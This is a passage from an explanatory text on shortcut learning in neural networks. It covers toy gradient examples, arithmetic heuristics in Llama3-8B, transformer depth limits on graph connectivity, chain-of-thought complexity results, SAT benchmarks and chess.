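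Language models of the same period had a comparable weakness. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the training data, the first sentence often does imply the second when the two share most of their words, so a model can score well by checking for overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models on pairs for which this rule fails, such as "The manager phoned the driver" and "The driver phoned the manager", and the models did very poorly. Judging this pair correctly requires working out who phoned whom, which is a tractable problem.

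### How training arrives at a shortcut

These shortcuts have two causes, which a very small model can illustrate. Let the correct label $y$ be 1 or $-1$. The input contains a core cue, $c$, which always equals $y$, and a more conspicuous cue, $3s$, where $s$ is 1 or $-1$. The model's output is

$$f=w_1c+w_2(3s),$$

and its sign is the model's answer. Using either cue takes one multiplication, so computing cost plays no part in which one the model learns. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the squared error.

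Suppose first that $s$ equals $y$ in every training example. Any weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$ then give a loss of zero, whether the model uses the core cue, the conspicuous one or a mixture. Researchers call this *underspecification*. The dispatcher's ring-road records had the same problem, since they fitted both the bearing rule and the spanning-tree method. (An agent can also acquire a proxy goal this way, if that goal and the intended one earned the same reward in training.)

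Many weights fit the data, so the training procedure determines which ones the model learns. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so $w_2$ grows three times as fast as $w_1$. The conspicuous cue is also three times as large as the core cue, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. When training ends, the core cue contributes 0.1 and the conspicuous cue 0.9. If the conspicuous cue later has the wrong sign, the output for a label of 1 is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, and the model gives the wrong answer. More training would not help because the loss is already zero, and more data of the same kind would not help either.

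If $s$ equals $y$ in only 90% of the training examples, the data are no longer ambiguous, because only $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$ give a loss of zero. But training reaches those weights slowly. With a step size of 0.01, and half the squared error as the loss, the conspicuous cue contributes 0.66 after 40 steps and the core cue 0.19, so the model is wrong on every example where $s$ differs from $y$. The core cue overtakes the conspicuous one only after about 158 steps. The tendency to learn simple or prominent cues first is called *simplicity bias*. A model whose training stops early can be left with a shortcut that fails on some of its own training examples.

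More data can eliminate a shortcut if the added examples include exceptions to it and training lasts long enough for the model to learn from them. A larger dataset alone may not be enough, because even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues observe in their 2020 review.

What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. In the star and moon pictures, neither height nor left-right position identifies the object by itself, so the location rule has to combine the two. The network still learned this rule because it was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so what it learned about stars in the top right corner did not carry over to the top left. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which according to Geirhos and colleagues would have prevented the location shortcut.

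### Colour before digits

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) examines why a network sometimes abandons an early shortcut and sometimes keeps it. The main experiments used coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and colour gave the right answer 90% of the time. The network learned to use colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digits only later. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variation among the images and digit class for about 17%, so colour was the more conspicuous cue.

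Li and colleagues' theory treats each training example as a player in an evolutionary game. An example can push the weights towards a part of the network that reads the core cue or towards a part that reads the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss, and choices with higher payoffs spread among the examples. They prove that, under their assumptions, every example ends up pushing towards the shortcut if each training step averages over the full dataset, and towards the core cue if each step uses a small random batch.

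Colour alone cannot fit the 10% of pictures that are exceptions. In this account, the network fits them by memorizing the random noise in those pictures. Colour plus a memorized list of exceptions then also fits the training data perfectly. This may be why adding noise to the pictures made the networks rely more on colour.

The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues, and the experiment supports only a weak version of its conclusion. On new pictures with the same mix of colours, the network trained on the full dataset at each step scored 97.1%, against 98.1% for one trained in batches of 128. A network that used only colour would have scored 90%. Even the network trained on the full dataset must therefore have got at least 71% of the exceptions right, which required using the digits. Batch size seems to have changed how much the network relied on colour,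 but neither network reached the extreme that the theorems describe. The formal definition of a shortcut is also very broad, because if a core cue exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

In these image tasks, an accidental correlation in the data made the shortcut possible. Language models also use shortcuts for arithmetic, where the exact method is easy and the shortcuts don't depend on such a correlation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing mainly on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

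They located the relevant parts with activation patching. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced a single component's output with its output for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. A large shift meant that the component mattered. Repeating this for every component gave them a *circuit*, the small part of the model that does the calculation. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there.

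To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activity. On a scale where 0 is a model with all its components averaged and 1 is the intact model, the circuit's score for the correct answer was 0.96. This score is for the whole circuit, so it doesn't mean that heuristics account for 96% of the model's accuracy.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. Many of them responded to patterns that a person can recognize:

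| Type of neuron | Example of what activates it |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The second number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The middle digit of the result is 6 |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

No single neuron of this kind computes 226 − 68, but a few together can pick out the answer. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only three end in 8 (158, 168 and 178), and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Many of the neurons each add a little to the scores of the results that fit their pattern, and the model outputs the result with the highest total rather than eliminating candidates one by one. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to supply information to later layers.

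Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that the rule covers. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. The drop was only partial because several other rules usually support the same answer.

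In another test, Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons from all the rules that apply to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. In one of the other models, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero. They conclude that the combination of heuristics explains most of the model's accuracy, though none of their tests measures that share as a single percentage.

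The school method of adding in columns works for numbers of any length. A model could instead memorize the answer for each of the roughly 90,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. The neurons fall between the two, since each one covers many pairs but only narrows down the answer. Partial rules can combine into an exact method within a fixed range, so they are closer to an algorithm than they might seem. For example, the remainders after dividing by 7, 11 and 13 together determine any whole number from 0 to 1,000.

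Llama3-8B's rules are not that reliable. It got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But on the prompts it got wrong, those neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

A model the size of Llama3-8B has enough computing capacity for three-digit addition. Nikankin and colleagues cite much smaller, specialized networks that learned real algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. One obstacle for Llama3-8B may be that it receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which doesn't separate the digits a person would add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues say models that receive one digit at a time might work differently.

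Simplicity bias may also have contributed. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, step 23,000 of 143,000. Later training added more heuristics, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a different method replaced them.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

The heuristics are simpler when a model has to compare quantities in different units. The longer of 110 cm and 1.2 m depends on the sign of

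$$\log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2}+\log_{10}\frac{u_1}{u_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the sizes of the units. The first term is about 1.96 because 110 is much larger than 1.2, and the second is $-2$ because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The sum is $-0.04$, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model that has both terms needs only one addition to get the exact answer.

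Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them did well when one quantity was much larger than the other, and worse as the two got closer. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, comparing metric lengths, the formulas explained these shares of the variation on new questions:

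| What the formula uses | All questions | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sum | 69% | 2% |
| The two terms, with separate weights | 71% | 6% |
| Only the sign of each term | 82% | 76% |

In a close comparison, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. The exact sum hardly varies among these questions, so its low score on them isn't very informative. The 76% is more informative, because the signs record only which number is larger and which unit is larger, not by how much.

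When the units differ, the two signs always conflict in a close comparison, because the terms nearly cancel. A model that relies on the signs will then follow whichever influences it more. If that is the unit, the model will correctly choose 1.2 m over 110 cm, but it will also incorrectly choose 1.2 m over 130 cm.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened inside the models. They replaced the activity that seemed to encode the difference in numbers with activity from a second question, and at the same time replaced the activity for the difference in units with activity from a third. The answer changed as predicted more often than it did under the same intervention on the two total lengths. But the intervention on total lengths still did better than chance, so the models also seem to represent those to some extent.

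These methods compare explanations but do not identify a single mechanism that a model uses. Sasaki and colleagues say that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model. They also examined answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes out its reasoning. The model often converted the units explicitly and correctly, but it sometimes answered an easy comparison by writing that one quantity was clearly larger. A model with 4 billion parameters can therefore carry out the exact method, at least when it can write down the steps.

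### How consistent current models are

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Each model tried every question six times.

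The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole group right, meaning it answered each of the four versions correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

A drop like this is expected when one error in sixteen tries means failure. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a group only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

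The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

Most of the errors do not look like shortcuts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and many answers were off by one. A model that counts six keys on a ring of seven may have failed to make out a partly hidden key, rather than relied on a cue that used to accompany the right answer, although such a cue could also cause a visual error.

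Using more computation for reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the five best models, its group score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. The model could do the symbolic tasks, but it needed the extra reasoning steps to do them reliably.

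In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version in the question, or accepted a false premise. The altered puzzles are the clearest shortcuts in the study. In ordinary text, a question that looks like a famous riddle usually has the famous answer, but that answer is wrong when a key detail has changed. Reading the changed detail takes almost no computation. Altered puzzles and false premises together accounted for less than 1% of all answers, even on questions selected for having fooled a model. The percentages for causes of error are approximate because a different language model labeled them, though a second labeling model agreed with it on 84% of cases.

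The variants give further but ambiguous evidence. A model that failed one variant of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three, so it usually had the skill that the question required. A shortcut would produce this pattern if its cue were misleading in only one variant, but so would an object that is hard to see in only one picture. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 on the other three. To find out whether a misleading cue was responsible, someone would have to change one detail of that variant at a time, much as Geirhos and colleagues did when they moved the stars.

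## How a model's computing budget decides between algorithm and heuristic

Most of the models in those examples could have computed the intended function on every input. A model's computing budget, the computation it can use for one answer, may instead be enough for only some inputs. A model trained on the dispatcher's records might be able to run an exact method for six stops but not for sixty, and the records include both short and long lists. Training on both might lead the model to approximate even on the short lists. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that examples beyond a model's budget can teach it a heuristic that it then also uses on examples within its budget.

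*Transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models, pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer compares every position in the input with the others and copies information between those that match. A layer can perform many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can be performed in sequence.

### Why two layers reach nine links

Suppose a flood has closed many roads, and the delivery company needs to know, for every pair of addresses, whether a van can still get from one to the other. In mathematics, the addresses are *nodes*, the open roads are *links*, the map is a *graph*, and the question is *graph connectivity*. An ordinary computer can answer it easily. A program can start at one address, mark every address one link away, then every address one link further, and stop when there is nothing new to mark.

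Another exact method, matrix powering, suits a transformer better. It represents the map as a table $A$ with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and with 1s along the diagonal. $A^2$, the product of $A$ with itself, has a positive entry wherever two nodes are at most two links apart. $A^k$ has a positive entry wherever they are at most $k$ links apart, so on a map of $n$ nodes, $A^n$ shows whether each pair is connected.

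Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer that stores each layer's result beside the earlier ones. It starts from $h=[\,I\;\;A\,]$, where $I$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With the simplest choice of weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the first layer computes

$$(hh^{\top})h=(I+A^2)\,[\,I\;\;A\,]=[\,I+A^2\;\;\;A+A^3\,].$$

The highest power is now 3. The second layer multiplies three such tables together, which gives $A^9$, and $L$ layers give $A^{3^L}$.

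The same calculation is easier to follow on a single road with addresses numbered 0 to 10. At the start, each row of the table lists an address and its immediate neighbours. In the first layer, rows 0 and 2 match because both contain address 1, so the model copies row 2 into row 0, which then extends to address 3. The same layer extends row 6 to cover addresses 3 to 9. In the second layer, rows 0 and 6 match because both contain address 3, and copying row 6 into row 0 extends it to address 9. Row 0 cannot reach address 10 in this layer because the rows that contain address 10 begin at address 4 (row 7) or later, while row 0 extended only to address 3 before the copy.

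No other nonnegative weights do better. If the weights ever produce a positive score for two unconnected nodes, no later layer can cancel it, and the model is wrong about that graph. If they never do, information can travel at most $3^L$ links. Ye and colleagues conclude that for any such weights, the model fails on some graph with nodes $3^L+1$ links apart. Their trained models had the same limit, even though training allowed negative weights. Two-layer models were over 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 links apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links.

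### Two chains and two cliques

Ye and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, with each pair of nodes linked with probability 0.08. They counted a graph as correct only if the model was right about every pair. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs.

They also tested the models on two kinds of unfamiliar graph: two separate chains of ten nodes, and two separate cliques of ten, where every node in a clique links directly to every other. Scores fell to nearly zero on both. Yet the ends of each chain are nine links apart, just within the limit, and in a clique the input table already contains the answer for every pair. Adding layers and searching for better training settings did not help.

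The scoring rule is strict because a 20-node graph has 190 pairs, all of which must be right. If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of pairs right would get only 0.3% of graphs entirely right. A score near zero therefore shows that the models were not running an exact algorithm, though they may still have been right about most pairs. Both kinds of test graph are off-distribution. By direct calculation, a billion random graphs of this sort would include about three made of two ten-node chains, and almost certainly none made of two ten-node cliques.

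### The algorithmic and heuristic channels

The correct answers don't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer of the simplified model respects this symmetry, its weights consist of blocks of the form $aI+bJ$, where every entry of $J$ is 1. This is because a block stays the same under every renumbering only if it has one value along the diagonal and one value everywhere else. Trained models came close to this form even though it wasn't imposed on them.

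For the block that compares rows of $A$, the score for nodes $i$ and $k$ is

$$a\,(A^2)_{ik}+b\,d_i d_k.$$

Here $(A^2)_{ik}$ is the number of neighbours that nodes $i$ and $k$ share, and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, counting each node as its own neighbour. The first term belongs to what Ye and colleagues call the *algorithmic channel*, which follows links and computes matrix powers. The second belongs to the *heuristic channel*, which predicts a connection when both nodes have many links, wherever those links lead.

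Counting links is a shortcut that works fairly well on random graphs, where the nodes with the most links usually belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two separate cliques of ten nodes. Every node has ten neighbours, so the heuristic term is $100b$ for any pair, even two nodes in different cliques, which share no neighbours.

Pairs beyond the limit strengthen this shortcut because only the heuristic channel can raise $q$, the predicted probability that they are connected. For two nodes ten links apart, for example, a two-layer model's algorithmic channel gives a score of zero whatever its weights are. Under the loss that Ye and colleagues analyse, a small increase in the score of an unconnected pair raises the loss by one unit, while the same increase for a connected pair lowers it by $(1-q)/q$ units. At $q=0.99$ the reduction is about 0.01, so one unconnected pair outweighs 98 connected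 ones. At $q=0.05$ it is 19, so one connected pair outweighs 18 unconnected ones. The algorithmic channel soon brings nearby pairs close to $q=1$, after which they contribute almost nothing, but distant pairs keep a low $q$ and continue to push $b$ upwards.

Early in training, every connected pair has a low $q$, so both channels grow. In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. The heuristic channel's share of the weights then shrank. Whether it shrinks to zero depends on the balance between the gain from connected pairs and the penalty from unconnected ones, and the theorem showing that it does assumes the penalty is larger.

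The theory is clearest about connected graphs that contain distances beyond the limit, since these only ever strengthen the heuristic channel. Such graphs must be very rare in the 20-node experiment, because a random graph with those settings has on average four nodes with no links. In a disconnected graph with one long path, the two forces oppose each other, and the theory doesn't determine which is stronger. Removing the distant pairs gives better evidence that they caused the failure.

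### Removing graphs beyond the limit

Ye and colleagues repeated the training using only graphs whose distances were all within the model's limit. In the one-layer model, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%, and the heuristic channel no longer grew. The ordinary two-layer transformer, trained only on 20-node graphs with distances of at most nine, generalized to the two chains, which the same model could not do when trained on unrestricted graphs. It also did better on the cliques.

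The filter can be imperfect. When Ye and colleagues mixed a small share of the excluded graphs back in, the simplified model still made perfect predictions on the chains as long as the algorithmic channel held more than roughly 90% of the weights. But making the filter too strict hurt performance. A one-layer model has a limit of three links. When trained on distances of at most two, it handled the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, and when trained on distances of up to four, it struggled on both. A cut-off at exactly three worked best, so the model needed the hardest examples that it could still compute.

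This may explain why adding layers didn't help. Three layers reach 27 links, and connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 links apart, so none of a three-layer model's training graphs exceed its limit, but none reach it either. Training on graphs beyond the limit is therefore one way for a model to end up with a heuristic, but these experiments show that this can also happen when every example is within the limit.

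An ordinary computer can determine connectivity on 20 nodes almost instantly, so the difficulty is not NP-hardness. The problem is hard only relative to what two layers can do. The labels were also all correct. The experiment shows that training on pairs the model cannot compute can worsen its answers on pairs it can compute.

If the same thing happened with delivery routes, a company might get better routes on mornings with few stops by leaving the sixty-stop mornings out of the training data. It would first have to know its model's limit. Ye and colleagues could calculate theirs from the number of layers, but nobody has such a formula for chess positions or medical records. They also trained small models from scratch on a single task, so it is uncertain how strong the effect is in a large model trained on many tasks.

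A model with a small computing budget can still learn a heuristic that takes the whole problem into account. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write out the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to ten nodes. The models were right on 99.42% of test questions, all on graphs absent from the training data. *Spectral Journey* found no sign of the textbook methods, which build up shortest distances step by step. Instead, the first layer seemed to give each link a position in space, with links that were close in the graph placed near each other. The second layer compared the links at the current node with those at the destination. When Cohen and colleagues programmed this method directly, always following the link nearest the destination, it scored 99.32%. The method is a heuristic, but it uses the structure of the whole graph.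 The transformers' errors occurred mostly where several paths were almost as short as the best one.

### What written steps add to the budget

For any fixed number of layers, some distances are too long. The general version of this limit involves the complexity class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using simple logic gates and gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. Connectivity is probably outside it, so *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats this as evidence that such transformers cannot decide connectivity on graphs of every size. Wider layers don't remove the limit, since *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even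 if its width grows polynomially with the input.

A language model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can pass its earlier results through all its layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows how this lets a transformer imitate a circuit of any depth by writing down the output of one gate at a time, taking $T$ steps for $T$ gates. Similarly, a two-layer model that could write down an address nine links along a road, and continue from there, would need 11 such notes to follow a road of 100 links.

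How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the model remains in TC⁰, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits to Merrill and Sabharwal. A model that writes enough steps can therefore carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including the one for connectivity. This result shows that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that it does not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use the steps effectively.

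If P ≠ NP, a model that runs polynomially many steps, each taking polynomial time, must fail on some inputs of any NP-hard problem, because its total running time is still polynomial. As before, the assumption has to be slightly stronger if the weights may differ for every input size. Exponentially many steps would be enough, and a model may be able to run that many on small inputs.

Making the network larger instead of letting it write has the same limitation. If a network could give the exact length of the shortest way to finish any partly completed delivery round, the dispatcher could easily find the best route by comparing the possible next stops and picking the best one each time. Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *The (Un)Scalability of Heuristic Approximators for NP-Hard Search Problems* that if P ≠ NP, no network can compute these exact lengths in polynomial time.

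They also looked for the smallest network that could match the exact values to within a set error on three NP-hard problems. The number of parameters needed grew roughly exponentially with problem size at first. For delivery rounds it levelled off at around seven cities, where errors on new examples began to rise, which suggests that the networks were fitting their training examples rather than the function. Held–Karp solves a seven-city problem in only about 6,000 steps, so growth at such small sizes may reflect how these networks learn more than it reflects NP-hardness.

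### Planning without writing anything down

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far language models can plan when they have to answer immediately. The task resembles a depot with several roads leading out, each with the same number of stops. The model receives all the links in the network and the last stop on one road, and has to name that road's first stop. The roads look identical from the depot, so the model has to trace the links between the depot and the destination. The number of stops on each road sets the depth of the search.

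Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single depth and gave it only the final answers. They then recorded the greatest depth at which it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of roads, which is a generous criterion.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
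| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, on roads longer than in training | Fine-tuning on shorter roads | 8 |

Models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but the last row shows that models trained on a depth of five could solve some problems at those same depths. The models that failed therefore had enough layers in their budget for the longer searches but didn't discover the method. The training signal is all or nothing, so a model that follows six links out of seven does no better than one that guesses. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead when the training data mixed short searches with long ones.

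In both studies, the mix of difficulties in the training data decided whether a model learned an algorithm it was able to run. Ye and colleagues' models learned a heuristic because some examples were too hard for them. Xu and colleagues' models learned only to guess a neighbour of the depot because there were no easier examples to build on.

The difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the destination. Twenty training updates were then enough for searches of 20 steps, the longest they tried. The researchers see this as good news for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, because a model that cannot plan far ahead without writing has to write its plan down. However, the evidence comes from one artificial task, and models might be able to plan further without writing on tasks that give more clues along the way.

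Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied a model that writes down each move of a search as it goes. Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbouring node if there is one and otherwise goes back a step. A two-layer transformer can do this with two attention heads. One gives a high score to every unvisited neighbour, and the other gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived, so the model backtracks only when it cannot move forward. With a single layer, the amount of information the model handles at once must grow with the square of the number of nodes, $N$. With two layers, it grows only in proportion to $N\log N$. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, these amounts are a million and about 10,000.

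More layers let the model look ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with $k$ layers, for any $k$ of at least 3, that checks whether a move leads to the target within $1+2^{k-3}$ links. The range is 2 links with three layers, 5 with five and 33 with eight. The look-ahead doesn't guarantee the shortest path, and the model uses ordinary depth-first search when the target is out of range.

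Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer search and that the search it finds works on every graph with the same number of nodes. They trained only on searches of one small graph, with its nodes renamed at random. The conditions were very favourable, since they built the first layer by hand, fixed part of the second and chose the starting weights. Even so, in a test with 16 nodes, the model handled most situations correctly early in training but needed about 500 times as long for nodes with a link straight back to where the search had come from. They add that large trained models seem to search approximately, guided by heuristics, rather than in this exact way.

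### Whether reasoning models search or guess

Since 2024, AI companies have trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers often test them on 3-SAT, a problem made of clauses that each list three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Almost every random formula has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none does when there are many. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the change at about 4.267 clauses per variable, and ordinary solvers need the most computation near that ratio.

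A model's accuracy near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables can be misleading. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas. In one experiment, the formulas had 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, and the models tended to call every formula satisfiable. A model that always does so is almost always right at a ratio of 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5.5, so its accuracy drops sharply near the hardest ratio even if it ignores the formula. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models how many decision points their search had involved. A solver's count peaks near the hardest ratio, but the models' reported counts did not, though the models may simply be bad at reporting them.

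To separate reasoning from guessing, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if a model got both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The reasoning models scored higher than the others, and models with higher scores more often produced settings that satisfied the formula. But performance dropped as the formulas grew, and Zhang and colleagues describe the models' abilities as very limited above 25 variables. On 2-SAT, a tractable version with two conditions per clause, GPT-5 and some other reasoning models still scored very highly with more than 50 variables.

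Accuracy can fall as problems grow, even when the task is tractable. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used tasks that an efficient procedure can solve and found that the number of correct answers fell exponentially with problem size. A small chance of an uncorrected error at each step would be enough to cause this, because larger problems take more steps.

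Comparing tractable and NP-hard versions of similar problems, such as 2-SAT and 3-SAT, is more informative. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) made this comparison for 12 families of problems, after AI agents rewrote them to be harder. All 12 models did worse on the NP-complete versions, by 9 to 54 percentage points. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% of the tractable versions and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones on a single try.

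Complexity class, however, is only a rough guide to which problems a model will fail. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) also found that accuracy generally fell as problems required more computation. But one model, Light-R1-32B, scored 100% on an NP-hard task and only 62% on one that takes linear time. An NP-hard problem can be easy at the sizes tested, and some classic problems may be especially common in training data.

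Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared unsatisfiable formulas that have similar numbers of clauses per variable but differ greatly in how much work a standard solver must do. The solver hit about 50 times as many dead ends on the largest hard formulas as on the easy ones. Three language models (Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3) showed no consistent difference. Two did better on the formulas that were easy for the solver and one did worse, for an average gap of 1.7 percentage points.

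In a second test, Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses of formulas that Llama 3.3 had always judged correctly. These changes don't alter the problem, but accuracy fell from 100% to under 7%. Llama 4's accuracy didn't drop, but it had already been wrong about all the originals. For Llama 3.3, at least, the correct answers must have depended on how the formulas were written.

Verma's comparison is limited because the formulas are hard only for solvers that use a particular kind of proof. A program that treated them as sums of odd and even numbers would solve both types quickly. Testing models that guess also cannot show which formulas would be hard for a model that searches. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, writes long reasoning, but Verma left it out of the main comparison because it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas.

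Stronger models do search in their written reasoning. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problems about sets of preferences. On problems of size 10, where they often succeeded, the models listed candidate solutions and checked them case by case, or used a version of the correct algorithm that they had to complete by trial and error. The same approach failed on larger problems, which had too many candidates.

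Writing out more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's search succeed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that on more complex puzzles, the reasoning could get longer and still be invalid, or become repetitive, even with a large token budget.

In the preference study, some models seemed to stop searching and guess that no solution existed, an answer the prompt allowed. Several models rarely gave this answer at size 10 but gave it far more often at size 30. These guesses were marked correct when a problem had no solution. Once the prompt no longer offered that option, most models' accuracy on those problems fell sharply.

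## Chess and Go players tested in unfamiliar positions

Chess and Go are useful for studying how models handle hard problems because people have recorded an enormous number of games but have never learned to play perfectly. Researchers can also set up any position, however unlikely, and score a model's move by comparing it with a strong program's choice or by playing out the game.

The ideal function gives the best move in every position. In the early 1980s, complexity theorists proved that no polynomial-time method can decide who wins from every position in chess on an $n \times n$ board, or in Go under its basic rule against immediate repetition. These proofs do not assume P ≠ NP, but they require games that can last exponentially many moves. If a rule such as chess's fifty-move rule limits games to polynomially many moves, the conclusion depends on an unproven assumption.

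A table of perfect play for the real boards would be impossibly large. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$. A computer that listed a billion billion of them every second would need about $10^{154}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Chess has fewer positions, but still more than $10^{40}$. Even the strongest programs only approximate the ideal function, so a researcher who scores a model against them is using an imperfect standard.

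### Stockfish without the search

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer could learn to make the same judgments without searching. This is amortized inference applied to planning, since Stockfish does all the searching in advance, when it labels the training data.

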